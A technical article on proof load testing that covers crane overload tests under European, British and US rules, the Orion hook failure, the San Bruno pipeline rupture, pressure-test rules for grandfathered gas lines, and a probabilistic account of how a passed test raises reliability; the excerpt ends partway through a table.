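Crews load each new crane beyond its rating before handing it over to its owner. They test the crane that will go into service because crane makers, unlike satellite makers, seldom have a spare unit to use only for testing, and many cranes are too big to assemble anywhere but the place where they will work. The service load is the crane's rating, or maximum working load, and most rules set the proof ratio between 1.1 and 1.25.

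### Before first use

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC*, which covers machinery in general, requires two tests on all lifting machinery before it enters service. In the static test, the crew inspects the crane, applies a load above its rating, removes the load and inspects the crane again for damage. In the dynamic test, the crew runs the crane through its movements with a smaller overload to check that it works properly. The crane must also stay upright in both tests, since even a crane with a strong boom can tip over.

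As a general rule, the static load is 1.25 times the rating for powered machines and 1.5 times for hand-operated ones and for accessories such as slings and shackles. The dynamic load is 1.1 times the rating. It is lower because movement adds a force of its own. When a hoist accelerates a load upwards, or brakes it on the way down, the pull on the rope is

F = m(g + a)

where m is the mass of the load, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and a is the acceleration. For 110 tonnes in motion to pull as hard as 125 tonnes at rest, a has to be about 1.3 m/s². A load descending at 0.3 metres per second reaches that figure if the brake stops it in a little under a quarter of a second. An abrupt stop in the dynamic test can therefore strain the ropes and girders as much as the static test does. The consequences of a fault are also worse, because a load that slips during a static test is only just off the ground.

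OSHA (2009), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, wrote in a letter to the crane maker Konecranes that employers must run a rated load test on new and altered overhead cranes. The test load may not exceed 125 per cent of the rating unless the maker recommends otherwise. The original 1971 text also advised that the rating should not exceed 80 per cent of the load the crane had held in the test. Together these provisions allowed only one test load, 125 per cent of the rating. OSHA deleted the 80 per cent sentence in 1984 along with other advisory wording, which left a maximum test load but no explicit minimum. The remaining text was unclear enough that in 1994 one of OSHA's regional offices told the same correspondent that no load test was necessary.

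Federal rules for certifying shore-based cranes, reproduced by FindLaw, set the test load at 10 per cent above the rating for cranes with a boom and 25 per cent above it for cranes with a trolley. The crew must test a boom crane at its longest and shortest reach, with the boom pointing in the least stable direction. For cranes on ships, according to CustomsMobile, the overload is 25 per cent for ratings up to 20 tons, 5 tons for ratings between 20 and 50 tons, and 10 per cent for higher ratings. If a hydraulic crane's pressure limit prevents it from lifting 25 per cent above its rating, testing it with the greatest load it can lift is enough.

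In Britain, makers of tower cranes generally follow a European standard that sets a static test at 125 per cent and a dynamic test at 110 per cent. According to the Construction Plant-hire Association, a trade body for machinery hire firms, they run both tests on every crane when it is first erected, usually on the building site.

| Rules or practice | Equipment | Test load for a rating of 100 tons or tonnes |
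|---|---|---|
| European Union | Powered crane | 125 static, 110 moving |
| European Union | Sling, shackle or other accessory | 150 static |
| Britain | Tower crane | 125 static, 110 moving |
| United States | Overhead crane in a workplace | No more than 125, unless the maker recommends otherwise |
| United States | Shore-based crane with a trolley | 125 |
| United States | Shore-based crane with a boom | 110 |
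| United States | Crane on a ship | 110 |

The lower American figure for boom cranes makes sense because these cranes can tip over. In some positions their ratings depend on the strength of the structure, but in others the maker sets the rating as a percentage of the load that would tip the crane. If that percentage is 85, a test at 110 per cent of the rating takes the crane to 93.5 per cent of its tipping load, while a test at 125 per cent would tip it over. A European maker has to test at 125 per cent without tipping the crane, and so must set the rating below 80 per cent of the tipping load.

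### Testing a crane rated at 100 tonnes

Consider a new overhead crane in a European factory. A trolley carries the hoist along a pair of girders, which span 24 metres and run on rails along the walls. The crew has a 5-tonne lifting frame and 24 steel blocks of 5 tonnes each, all with certified weights. The frame counts as part of the load.

LEEA, a trade association for the lifting industry, puts the overload test last in its guidance *2.8.2 Cranes*. The crew first compares the installed crane with its design, then tries the controls, limit switches and emergency stops, and does the electrical safety checks. To test the switch that stops the hook at the top of its travel, the crew raises the empty hook towards it, slowly at first and then faster.

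The first heavy lift is 100 tonnes, made up of the frame and 19 blocks. The crew checks the lifting and travelling speeds and, with the trolley at mid-span, measures how far the girders sag. IPESearch's *Maintaining compliance with crane safety* explains that the maker now has to state a deflection limit for each crane, because a heavy-duty crane bends so little that it could bend much more than it should and still pass a looser general limit. Suppose the maker's figure is 30 mm at the rated load. British practice allows a difference of 10 per cent, so a sag of up to 33 mm passes. If the sag is 36 mm, the examiner has to look for the reason, but the crane does not necessarily fail.

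For the static test, the crew lifts the 100 tonnes a hand's breadth off the floor at mid-span, where the girders bend most, then adds the other five blocks. The crane's overload limiter would normally prevent this, so the crew has to override it and reset it afterwards. With 125 tonnes on the hook, the girders should sag about 37.5 mm, in proportion to the load. The crew holds the load for ten minutes and watches its height above the floor. If the load sinks while the girders stay still, the brake or another part of the hoist is slipping.

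The crew then lowers the load, checks that the girders have returned to their original level and inspects the welds, bolts and hook. It repeats the lift with the trolley near one end of the span, because that puts most of the weight on one rail and the columns beneath it.

For the dynamic test, the crew removes three blocks, leaving 110 tonnes. It raises and lowers the load at normal speed, stops it partway and starts again, and drives the trolley and the bridge along their rails. If the controls allow several movements at once, the crew must combine them because the directive requires testing under the least favourable conditions.

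The crane fails if the static test leaves a permanent bend or visible defect, if a brake cannot hold the load, or if a movement does not work properly under 110 tonnes. If it passes, the owner knows that the girders, hook and hoist held 125 tonnes in the positions tested.

The owner learns much less about the ropes. The directive generally requires ropes, including their end fittings, to have a guaranteed strength of five times their working load, so ropes working at that limit should hold the equivalent of 500 tonnes on the hook. They would pass the static test with little more than a quarter of that strength. Makers establish rope strength separately, by testing each type of rope.

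### Periodic examination instead of another overload

The Construction Plant-hire Association reports that most makers of mobile cranes do not recommend routine overload tests. Repeating the test may seem natural because ropes fray, brake linings wear thin and steel cracks, and British owners of mobile cranes often did so every four years. The association calls this habit a legacy of regulations from 1961, which the government repealed in 1998.

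British law now relies on "thorough examination". According to *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment*, guidance from the national safety regulator, HSE, a competent person must examine equipment that lifts people, and all lifting accessories, every six months. Other lifting equipment needs an examination every 12 months, unless a written scheme sets different intervals. The examiner may work for the owner but should not be the person who maintains the equipment. Examiners look for defects, try the controls and measure wear, and may order a load test if they think one is needed. HSE says that most equipment does not need routine testing and that some overload tests cause damage.

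LEEA's *4.10.4 Thorough examination*, which covers lever hoists (small hand-operated lifting devices), raises several objections to overload testing, including the damage it can cause. Repeated overloads can wear out a hoist and, as in pressure vessels, lengthen a fatigue crack without revealing it. LEEA attributes most structural failures to fatigue and argues that a thorough examination can find fatigue cracks but an overload test will not.

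That argument is slightly overstated, because an overload does expose a crack that is already close to breaking the part. But few crane owners do the crack-size calculation needed to work out, after a pass, when the next test is due.

A second objection, which applies mainly to cranes with booms, is that one load test may not check both strength and stability, because the crane's rating changes with the length and angle of the boom. Suppose a mobile crane can lift 100 tonnes close to its base but only 8 tonnes at a reach of 30 metres. A test at 30 metres with 8.8 tonnes checks whether the crane will tip, but hardly strains a hook that must also carry 100 tonnes. Testing near the base strains the hook but reveals little about stability at full reach. A crew could test dozens of combinations of boom length and angle, but each test would add to the wear.

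Even a well-chosen load test gives only a pass or a fail on the day. An examiner who finds that a brake lining has lost 2 mm since last year, with 3 mm left before it needs replacing, can estimate how long it will last. The same brake might hold a 25 per cent overload on both visits, so the load test alone would not warn the owner that the lining was wearing out.

American practice varies. OSHA (1993) told a construction company whose contract called for tests at 110 per cent of a crane's rating that OSHA does not require routine tests above the rating. The federal certification rules for shore-based cranes, however, require a proof test every four years, with an examination each time. An industry article, *Understand The Basics Of Load Test Requirements*, recommends the same interval for existing overhead cranes, at 100 to 125 per cent of the rating. A test at 100 per cent demonstrates no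 margin, but it is a reasonable compromise for an owner who mainly wants to check the brakes and controls, since it puts no more load on the crane than ordinary work.

The documents from the British bodies and OSHA contain little evidence of how often load tests or examinations catch dangerous faults. The Construction Plant-hire Association's members also have a commercial interest in avoiding tests, which cost money and keep cranes off hire. Still, the case for examination is stronger for ordinary wear, because the examiner can see it developing.

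### After a repair or alteration

An overload test is more useful after someone has replaced a boom section or rebuilt a hoist. The original test did not cover the new parts, which have never carried a load in that crane. The likely faults also change to mistakes in the work, such as loose bolts, a wrongly threaded rope or a badly adjusted brake, which an overload can expose at once.

OSHA requires load tests before a new or altered overhead crane enters use, to reveal any significant error in repair or installation. The shore-crane rules require a new proof test after important alterations and after repairs to major components that have failed or been damaged. LEEA objects to routine overload tests but makes an exception for significant modification or repair. HSE requires a thorough examination after a major change but leaves the choice of test to the competent person.

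A single overload test after a repair also does less cumulative damage than one every few years. If the repair affected only a limit switch, though, there is little reason to strain the whole crane.

### The collapse on the Orion

On 2 May 2020, Liebherr was testing the crane on the Orion, a new ship for installing offshore wind turbines, at its yard in Rostock, Germany. The crane was the most powerful Liebherr had ever developed. The ship still belonged to its Chinese builder, COSCO, according to *Accident on board of offshore installation vessel ‘Orion 1’* (2020), a statement by DEME, the Belgian company that was due to take delivery later that month.

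In the last overload test, the crew was to reach a load of 5,500 tonnes by lifting a barge. Water supports a floating barge, so the pull on the hook grows as the crane raises it. The hook broke at about 2,600 tonnes. Liebherr's *Accident During Overload Test* (2020) reports that two people went to hospital and paramedics treated ten more on site. The company estimated the damage in the high double-digit millions.

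Wire Rope Exchange's *RopeBlock Issues Statement on Crane Test Accident in Rostock* gives the hook's capacity as 5,000 tonnes, so the planned load was 110 per cent of capacity. The hook broke at 52 per cent of capacity, so a heavy lift in ordinary service could also have broken it, perhaps at sea with a turbine foundation hanging from it. The test served its purpose in that it exposed a dangerously weak part before the ship went to work.

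The load test exposed the weakness in the hook but caused great damage, because the crew tested the hook as part of the whole crane. A boom under load bends like a fishing rod, and when the hook broke, the crane swung back and collapsed. Pulling on the hook alone, with a load well above 2,600 tonnes, would presumably have exposed the same weakness with no boom attached. That test would have needed a very large rig, and it would not have replaced the final lift, which also had to check the boom, the winches and the ship.

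Ropeblock, the Dutch company that designed the hook, had another firm manufacture it. Project Cargo Journal's *Hook designer Ropeblock “appalled” by Orion accident* reported that an authorised body had verified the design beforehand. That review could not reveal a manufacturing fault, but nobody had shown that the hook had one. Ropeblock thought the hook's stem had broken, for reasons still unknown.

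Liebherr reported that the authorities and experts agreed that the broken hook had caused the accident. It also ruled out any design or production error in the crane, because it had bought the hook from a supplier. That was a strong conclusion three days after the accident, when the company did not yet know why the hook had broken. A DEME spokesperson was more cautious, saying in Offshore WIND's *Orion Crane Collapse Probe Points to Hook Failure* (2020) that the first findings pointed to the hook but the cause needed further investigation.

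The failure gave a close estimate of that hook's strength but little information about the strength of the rest of the crane, which had held 2,600 tonnes in that lift before it was severely damaged. Liebherr's *The power of determination*, an account of the rebuilding, says that the crane had passed all its earlier tests but gives neither their loads nor a reason for the break. Liebherr made a new boom and parts of the supporting frame, and inspected the other main components. After the work finished in March 2022, the crew attempted the 5,500-tonne lift again, and the hook held.

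## Pressure testing old gas pipelines after San Bruno

Rules for cranes and pressure vessels generally require a load test before first use, but no US federal rule required one for gas pipelines until 1970. Transmission lines carry gas at high pressure over long distances. By 1970, operators had laid about 180,000 miles of the onshore transmission lines that existed in 2011, more than half of the national total, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2011). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, was writing about one of these older lines, which had burst under a suburb in 2010.

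### The pipe under San Bruno

At 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline 30 inches (76 cm) in diameter ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The pipeline, Line 132, belonged to the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E). The rupture threw a 28-foot length of pipe out of the ground and left a crater 72 feet long, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The gas caught fire, killing eight people, destroying 38 homes and damaging 70. PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the flow.

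PG&E had moved this part of the line in 1956 to make way for new housing. The section that later burst consisted of six short pieces of pipe, each made by rolling steel plate into a tube and welding the edges together. A sound seam of this kind has one weld on the inside and one on the outside, each going more than halfway through the wall. Three of the six pieces had no inside weld, according to *Critical crack path assessments in failure investigations* (Caligiuri, 2015). The NTSB found that the defect would have been visible at installation.

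Four months after the accident, the NTSB (2011) told PG&E that the company had recorded the pipe as seamless. No manufacturer made seamless pipe of that diameter in 1956, according to *NTSB*, the safety magazine ISHN's report on the findings. Any calculation of the line's strength from PG&E's records would therefore have been for a different type of pipe from the one in the ground.

A gas pipeline's maximum allowable operating pressure (MAOP) is the highest pressure at which an operator may legally run it. Line 132 had an MAOP of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 28 bar, and PG&E's own limit was 375 psi, according to NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010). On the afternoon of the accident, PG&E staff were working on a power supply at a terminal 39 miles away. A fault there cut the signal to a pressure-regulating valve, which opened fully, as designed. According to the state regulator,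 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a second valve that needed no signal then limited the pressure to about 386 psi. The pipe burst at that pressure, which was 96.5 per cent of its MAOP.

### What decades at the same pressure prove

California began requiring pressure tests of new pipelines in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970. In a built-up area such as San Bruno, a new line had to hold 1.5 times its MAOP, or 600 psi for a line like this one. Both governments exempted, or grandfathered, pipelines already in use. The federal exemption let operators set an untested line's MAOP at the highest pressure they had recorded in the five years before July 1970, as Hart Energy's *Urgent Safety Regulations* explains.

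Federal officials added the exemption at the last stage of drafting, without public comment. The NTSB traced it to a claim by the Federal Power Commission that thousands of miles of pipeline could not keep operating at their existing pressures under the proposed rule. The claim gave reason to worry about the gas supply but no evidence that the pipes were strong enough.

The engineering argument for grandfathering is that a pipe that has carried 400 psi for years will continue to carry it. This treats past service as a proof test with a ratio of exactly 1. As with pressure vessels, such a test guarantees no further life. Decades of survival are statistical evidence that ruptures are rare, but they do not show that a particular line has any strength to spare.

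The ratio can fall below 1 during a fault. Federal rules allow the pressure to rise up to 10 per cent above the MAOP before relief equipment must limit it. On a grandfathered line with a limit of 400 psi, that means 440 psi, which may be more than the pipe has ever held.

A related rule let operators treat manufacturing defects as stable, and so not inspect for them, as long as the pressure did not exceed its highest level of the previous five years. In December 2003 and December 2008, PG&E raised the pressure at the terminal to 400 psi to maintain that five-year high. This allowed the company to keep checking the line only for external corrosion, using a method that cannot detect a bad seam. A federal official testified that the rule was never meant to be used to avoid inspections.

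PG&E had twice raised the line's pressure to its MAOP, in effect testing it with gas under people's homes. The seam survived the second increase but failed 21 months later at 386 psi. The comparison is not exact, because the pressure at San Bruno may have been somewhat lower than at the terminal.

The NTSB concluded that grandfathering had no safety justification. It cited a 2004 industry report that dismissed the risk of fatigue only for pipelines that had held a pressure of at least 1.25 times their MAOP, and a 2007 government report that set the same condition for treating manufacturing defects as stable. Grandfathered lines have not met this condition.

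### How the test pressure limits the surviving flaws

The ratio of 1.25 is better supported by evidence than the ratios for pressure vessels. In the early 1950s, the Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation was converting wartime pipelines to carry natural gas. The pipelines had often failed in service because of manufacturing defects. On the advice of Battelle, a research laboratory, the company filled them with water and stressed the steel to between 100 and 109 per cent of its specified minimum yield strength, the lowest yield strength the specification allows. The pipes broke hundreds of times during the tests, but afterwards no manufacturing defect caused a failure in service.

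In *HYDROSTATIC TESTING-1* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000), the pipeline consultants John Kiefner and Willard Maxey write that by the late 1960s a standards committee had records of thousands of miles of pipeline that had withstood tests at 90 per cent or more of minimum yield strength and had not later ruptured from original defects. For a line that operates at 72 per cent of minimum yield strength, a test at 90 per cent gives a ratio of test pressure to operating pressure of 1.25, which became the industry standard and then a legal requirement.

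Kiefner and other researchers also burst many pipes with flaws of known size. They plotted the results as curves, one for each flaw depth, showing how the failure pressure falls as the flaw gets longer. To find which flaws a test rules out, an engineer draws a horizontal line across the curves at the test pressure. Any flaw whose failure pressure lies below the line would have burst the pipe. The table gives two readings for an example pipe that operates at 72 per cent of minimum yield.

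| Worst flaw that could remain | After holding only the operating pressure | After holding 1.25 times that pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of a flaw 10 inches long | 50 per cent of the wall | 32 per cent of the wall |
| Length of a flaw halfway through the wall | 10 inches | 4.5 inches |

The middle column describes a grandfathered line. It could contain a 10-inch flaw halfway through the wall, and any further growth would burst the pipe. After a test at 1.25 times the operating pressure, the worst remaining 10-inch flaw would have to deepen by another 18 per cent of the wall thickness before it could fail at the operating pressure.

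A higher test pressure would leave only smaller flaws, but a ratio of 1.39 already takes this pipe to its minimum yield strength. Kiefner and Maxey argue that operators can safely go further with modern pipe. Most of it is stronger than the specified minimum, and the soil around a buried pipe keeps it from shortening, which raises the pressure at which it yields. Texas Eastern tested 300 miles of pipe to as much as 113 per cent of minimum yield, then sent a measuring device through it. Of about 40,000 lengths of pipe, only 100 had expanded by 1 per cent or more.

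Crews can detect yielding by counting pump strokes. While the pipe is elastic, each extra 10 psi takes about the same number of strokes. If the number rises, some of the pipe is yielding or leaking, and Kiefner and Maxey advise crews to stop by the time it has doubled. On hilly ground, the weight of the water adds pressure at the bottom of the test section. Kiefner and Maxey recommend limiting the height difference within a section to 300 feet. A 300-foot difference still makes the pressure about 130 psi higher at the bottom than at the top.

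Lines in towns often work at lower stress, which leaves room for a more severe test. The stress around a pipe's wall is

σ = PD/2t

where P is the pressure, D the diameter and t the wall thickness. Line 132 had a wall 0.375 inches thick, so at 400 psi the stress was 16,000 psi. That is 38 per cent of the minimum yield strength of the steel in PG&E's records. A sound pipe of that steel could have held 1.7 times its MAOP at only 65 per cent of minimum yield.

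Even after a pipeline passes a test at 1.25 times its operating limit, growing flaws can quickly erode the margin. An oil pipeline in Arkansas held 1,082 psi in January 2006, which gave it an operating limit of 866 psi, but it ruptured in March 2013. The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA, 2016), found that manufacturing cracks had merged during service in a seam with areas of low toughness. Gas lines are usually less prone to fatigue than oil lines because gas is compressible, so their pressure fluctuates less.

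### Pressure reversals

Pipeline engineers saw pressure reversals long before they could explain them. In a pressure reversal, a flaw fails at a lower pressure than it has already held. In one experiment, researchers cut six flaws of equal length but different depths into a single piece of pipe and raised the pressure until the deepest one failed. The next three deepest had torn further into the wall without breaking through. The second-deepest flaw was now deeper than the failed flaw originally was, so it would probably have failed at a lower pressure than it had just held if the researchers had been able to load the pipe again.

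Large reversals are rare. Kiefner and Maxey used the results of one pipeline test with many failures to estimate the odds of a reversal each time the crew returned to the target pressure. They expected a drop of 1 per cent about once in 15 attempts, 2 per cent about once in 100, and 3 per cent about once in 1,000. For a line tested at 1.25 times its maximum operating pressure to fail at that maximum, the drop would have to be 20 per cent. Such a drop is possible. One flaw in another test failed 62 per cent below a pressure it had already held, though this was on the fifth cycle. If no flaw fails during a test, a later reversal is very unlikely.

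Caligiuri, an engineer at the consultancy Exponent, blames a pressure test for the San Bruno rupture. A single large load had made a small tear in the seam that broke, and a fatigue crack had grown from the tear over the years. He argues that PG&E tested the line to 500 psi when it was new and tore the seam without bursting the pipe. He points out that PG&E had no record of operating pressures that high, that a test at the pipe mill would have burst the piece outright, and that the NTSB had ruled out other causes such as corrosion and earthquakes.

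Caligiuri cites no record of a test in 1956. He infers one from the tear and from a 1955 industry code that recommended testing, though he notes that the code was voluntary and that few gas companies had adopted the practice. His employer, Exponent, also had an interest in the matter, because PG&E had brought in another of its engineers to help investigate a later pipe failure.

He estimated the burst pressure of each of the three badly welded pieces. The weakest, which was next to the one that ruptured, would have burst at 487, 555 or 682 psi, depending on the strength assumed for the metal.

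| Test of a line with an MAOP of 400 psi | Weakest piece bursts at 487 psi | At 555 psi | At 682 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 psi (1.25 times) | Bursts | Holds | Holds |
| 600 psi (1.5 times) | Bursts | Bursts | Holds |
| 680 psi (1.7 times) | Bursts | Bursts | Just holds |
| 748 psi (1.87 times) | Bursts | Bursts | Bursts |

The line could have survived the test that Caligiuri believes took place according to two of the three estimates, but not according to the lowest, which uses the NTSB's method. The table also supports the NTSB's caution in saying that a test at 600 psi would "likely" have exposed the defective pipe.

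If Caligiuri is right, a ratio of 1.25 was too low for this seam, because the test damaged the pipe, which then stayed in service for 54 years. His account therefore supports a more severe test rather than grandfathering. He agrees that the procedure PG&E adopted after the accident, which includes the last two pressures in the table, would have burst the pipe and led to its replacement.

### The spike test

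In a spike test, the crew holds the water in the pipe at high pressure for a few minutes, then at a lower pressure for several hours. Kiefner and Maxey recommend a peak of about five minutes, followed by eight hours at a pressure at least 5 per cent lower. The peak pressure determines which flaws can survive the test. The crew uses the long hold to look for leaks and to meet the legal minimum duration.

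A flaw close to failure can keep tearing at constant pressure, so keeping the peak short limits the damage. Reducing the pressure afterwards protects against reversals, because a flaw that survived the peak would have to lose more than 5 per cent of its demonstrated strength to fail during the hold, and even a 3 per cent loss is rare. To fail in service on a line with an MAOP of 400 psi, a flaw that had survived a peak of 748 psi would have to lose about 47 per cent.

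Operators of old lines can also raise the pressure until something breaks, repair it, and run the long test at least 5 per cent below the pressure at which it broke. A second failure is then unlikely. If the pressure reached is less than 1.25 times the old MAOP, the operator has to accept a lower MAOP.

The NTSB recommended in 2011 that regulators end grandfathering and require a pressure test with a spike on every gas transmission line built before 1970.

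### The 2019 rule on reconfirming MAOP

PHMSA took until October 2019 to issue a final rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2019), which is narrower than the NTSB's recommendation. It requires operators to reconfirm the MAOP of some onshore steel transmission lines, mostly where a rupture could hurt many people. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text as of August 2026 in *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation*.

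In densely populated and other "high consequence" areas, the rule covers lines without adequate records of a pressure test and grandfathered lines that operate at 30 per cent or more of minimum yield strength. It also covers these grandfathered lines in "moderate consequence" areas, but only if an inspection tool can travel through the pipe. By its recorded dimensions and steel grade, Line 132 would have been well above the 30 per cent threshold. A grandfathered line through open country can generally keep its old pressure limit.

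Operators can choose among six methods.

| Method | What the operator does | Pressure demonstrated, relative to the new MAOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure test | Tests the line and checks its material records | At least 1.25 |
| 2. Pressure reduction | Sets the limit below the highest pressure sustained in the five years before October 2019 | At least 1.25 |
| 3. Engineering critical assessment | Analyses whether the pipe is fit for its pressure | No fixed overload |
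| 4. Replacement | Lays new pipe | As for any new line |
| 5. Reduction on lines with a small danger zone | Lowers the limit, patrols the line and surveys it for leaks | 1.1 |
| 6. Alternative technology | Notifies PHMSA and justifies another method of analysis | No fixed overload |

Like grandfathering, the second method relies on past operation, but it restores the missing margin. If a line ran at 400 psi for a total of at least eight hours within a 30-day period, its new limit can be no higher than 320 psi. The old exemption would have left the limit at 400 psi. The operator avoids a shutdown for testing but loses capacity for as long as the new limit applies.

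An analysis under the third or sixth method depends on what the operator knows about the pipe. It could be more informative than a test if the operator has good inspection data for every flaw. If PG&E had applied such an analysis to its records of Line 132 without checking the pipe, it would have wrongly treated the pipe as seamless. The rule requires operators to verify or justify their data, which is meant to prevent this kind of error.

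Operators must finish reconfirming half of the affected mileage by 3 July 2028 and all of it by 2 July 2035. If a line comes under the rule later, for example because people have moved nearby, they get at least four years to reconfirm it. They may ask for up to one more year if practical constraints delay them. Some grandfathered pipe could therefore stay in service without reconfirmation until about 25 years after San Bruno.

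PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) reversed a 2022 interpretation and exempted pressure tests from before August 1970 from the detailed record-keeping rules that came later. The agency argued that federal law forbids applying such standards retroactively, and that invalidating old tests would cost the industry heavily. PHMSA (2025) reported in August 2025 that the Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, had asked it to reconsider and suspend the change. The new wording was still in the rule a year later.

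PHMSA's argument has some merit, because a pipe that held 600 psi in 1965 did so whether or not anyone kept the full chart. But a poor record may leave doubt about which pipe was tested, at what pressure, and what the operator has replaced since. PG&E's records, for example, wrongly listed the San Bruno pipe as seamless. Operators still need records that are "traceable, verifiable, and complete", and as of July 2025 PHMSA had not explained what this means for the oldest tests.

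In April 2026 PHMSA proposed a smaller change. The current rule appears to require operators to test samples of the steel they cut out during every pressure test, and the proposal would limit this to cases where material records are missing (PHMSA, 2026). The industry associations INGAA and GPA Midstream (2026) supported the proposal as removing "an unnecessary compliance step". The August text still contained the existing requirement. The testing costs extra, but it is one of the few checks that could catch an error in records that look complete.

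Two related rules have also changed. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a 2022 rule on pipeline repairs, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. PHMSA had required immediate action on cracks with a calculated failure pressure below a ratio of 1.25, and the court found that it had not adequately justified that threshold. The repair threshold depends on a calculation, whereas the evidence for 1.25 as a test ratio comes from pipes that held the pressure. In January 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) allowed operators to use modern risk management when the population near a line grows, instead of traditional methods that might have required a lower pressure or a new test.

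### What PG&E found when it tested

After the accident, the NTSB urged PG&E to search for reliable records of its lines in populated areas and to run spike and pressure tests where it could not find such records. In June 2011 the CPUC ordered the state's gas companies to test or replace certain lines with grandfathered pressure limits. According to Caligiuri, PG&E generally tested lines like Line 132 at 1.7 times their MAOP, with a spike 10 per cent higher.

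During Test 117, a section of old pipe on Line 300B ruptured or leaked at PG&E's Mile Post 284.14. In *Investigation of a Failure of Line 300B at Mile Post 284.14*, Rosenfeld (2012) traced the failure to an original weld defect that had survived the manufacturer's pressure test and showed no sign of growth in service.

The defect had been as stable as the old rule assumed and might have stayed in service for many more years without harm, so opponents of testing could reasonably cite this result. Before the test, though, nobody knew the defect was stable. The San Bruno seam had also lasted for decades, even though its crack had been growing, and PG&E had no inspection of either seam that could have distinguished the stable defect from the growing crack. The seam that failed under test released water instead of gas.

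The failure shows that a line could pass its test at the mill, serve for years, and still not hold the pressure PG&E now required. A single failure is not enough to estimate how common such defects are.

### Cost, supply and in-line inspection

To test a line in service, the operator has to shut it down, empty it of gas and fill it with water. A 30-mile section of 16-inch pipe takes almost 40,000 barrels (about 6,400 cubic metres), and the same length of 36-inch pipe takes five times as much. The water picks up residues from the pipe, so the operator has to treat it as hazardous afterwards. If the pipe breaks during the test, this water spills. Olenchuk and two other lawyers warned in *The National Transportation Safety Board's Report on San Bruno* (2011) that ending grandfathering could mean tests on thousands of miles of pipe, with service outages and significant costs.

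The outages are a serious objection, because some customers depend on very few lines. Line 132 was one of three that supplied all of San Francisco's gas. The 2019 rule addresses the objection by spreading the work over 16 years and by letting operators lower the pressure or use another method instead. The cost of testing also has to be weighed against the cost of a rupture. PG&E put the property damage at San Bruno at more than $220 million, according to PHMSA's *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*. That figure does not account for the deaths or the 51 people who needed hospital treatment.

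Operators also argue that inspection is better than testing. They can send an instrument through the pipe with the flow of gas to measure damage to the wall, then dig up and repair only the damaged places. Kiefner and Maxey preferred this to a water test wherever a tool could reliably find the relevant defects. For corrosion, they judged that even the tools of the 1970s gave better assurance than a test at 90 per cent of minimum yield, provided the operator dug up every spot where the tool showed more than 30 per cent of the wall gone. Repeated inspections can also show how fast a defect is growing, which a passed test cannot.

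The NTSB largely agreed, calling in-line inspection "uniquely promising", but found two practical limits. Many older lines have sharp bends or valves that block the tool, and some run at pressures too low to push it along. Witnesses at its hearing said existing tools could have detected the San Bruno defect but could not have travelled through Line 132 without major changes to the pipe. The NTSB therefore recommended both testing lines and rebuilding them to admit the tools.

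The other limit is reliability. The NTSB put the chance of detecting a known type of defect at 90 per cent at best, so a single run may miss one defect in ten. A second run improves the odds, though it may miss the same defect for the same reason. Cracks in welded seams are especially hard to detect. Investigators who reviewed 13 cases of seam inspection would not say that any of them gave full confidence in the seam. Some of these cases had been checked by later water tests or by breaking open the defects.

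## Calculating how much a survived load raises reliability

A pipe that has held its test pressure can still rupture later. The crack-size method gives the remaining life for the worst crack that could have survived the test, but not the probability that such a crack exists. A concrete bridge may not have a single crack that governs its strength. To estimate the probability of later failure, engineers have to state what they believed about the item's strength before the test, then calculate how much a pass should change that belief.

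### Strength as a probability distribution

Engineers usually have at least a rough idea of an item's resistance. Tests on similar items might show that the average resistance is 1.5 times the average load, and that about two-thirds of items have a resistance between 1.2 and 1.8 times that load. Engineers can draw this as a curve that is higher over more likely values. The area under any part of the curve is the probability that the resistance lies in that range. The largest load the item will meet is also uncertain, so engineers draw a second curve for it.

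The item fails if the load exceeds the resistance. To find the probability of failure, Pf, engineers take each possible load, multiply its probability by the chance that the resistance is lower, and add up the results. They often convert the answer into a reliability index:

β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf)

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed (bell-curve) quantity falls below its mean plus x standard deviations. Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. A β of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 44, a β of 3 to about 1 in 740, and a β of 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

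If load and resistance both follow bell curves, β is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin:

β = (mean R − mean S)/√(σR² + σS²)

Suppose the load has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the resistance has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then β is 0.5/0.316, or 1.58, and the item has a 5.7 per cent chance of failing. That chance is too high for a real bridge, but it makes the effect of a test easy to see.

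### Removing the weakest possibilities

The crew now loads the item to 1.2, and it holds. Its resistance cannot be below 1.2, so the engineers delete that part of the curve. The item had a 16 per cent chance of failing the test, so the remaining area is 0.84. Probabilities have to add up to one, and dividing what is left by 0.84 restores the total:

new f(r) = f(r)/(1 − F(P)) for r ≥ P, and 0 for r < P

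Here f(r) is the height of the old curve at strength r, P is the test load, and F(P) is the chance, before the test, that the resistance was below P. Every strength above 1.2 becomes 19 per cent more probable. The percentage increase is the same for a strength of 1.3 as for 2.0, because the item would have passed with either.

De Vries traces this cut-off method to three papers from 1984 and 1985, including Grigoriu and Hall's *Probabilistic Models for Proof Load Testing* (1984). Engineers had been working towards it for some time. Masanobu Shinozuka wrote about the best choice of proof load in 1969. Veneziano, Meli and Rodriguez (1978), in *Proof Loading for Target Reliability*, were already objecting that reliability models oversimplified the test by recording only failure or survival. (Crews also measure how a bridge bends and cracks under load, which can justify a lower test load.)

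After the pass, the item's failure probability drops from 5.7 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Some risk remains because the load has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 1.2, and the resistance may be only just above that. The table shows the effect of other test loads on the same item.

| Test load | Chance of failing the test | Failure probability after a pass | β after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
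| No test | – | 5.7 per cent | 1.58 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.06 |
| 1.1 | 9.1 per cent | 0.61 per cent | 2.51 |
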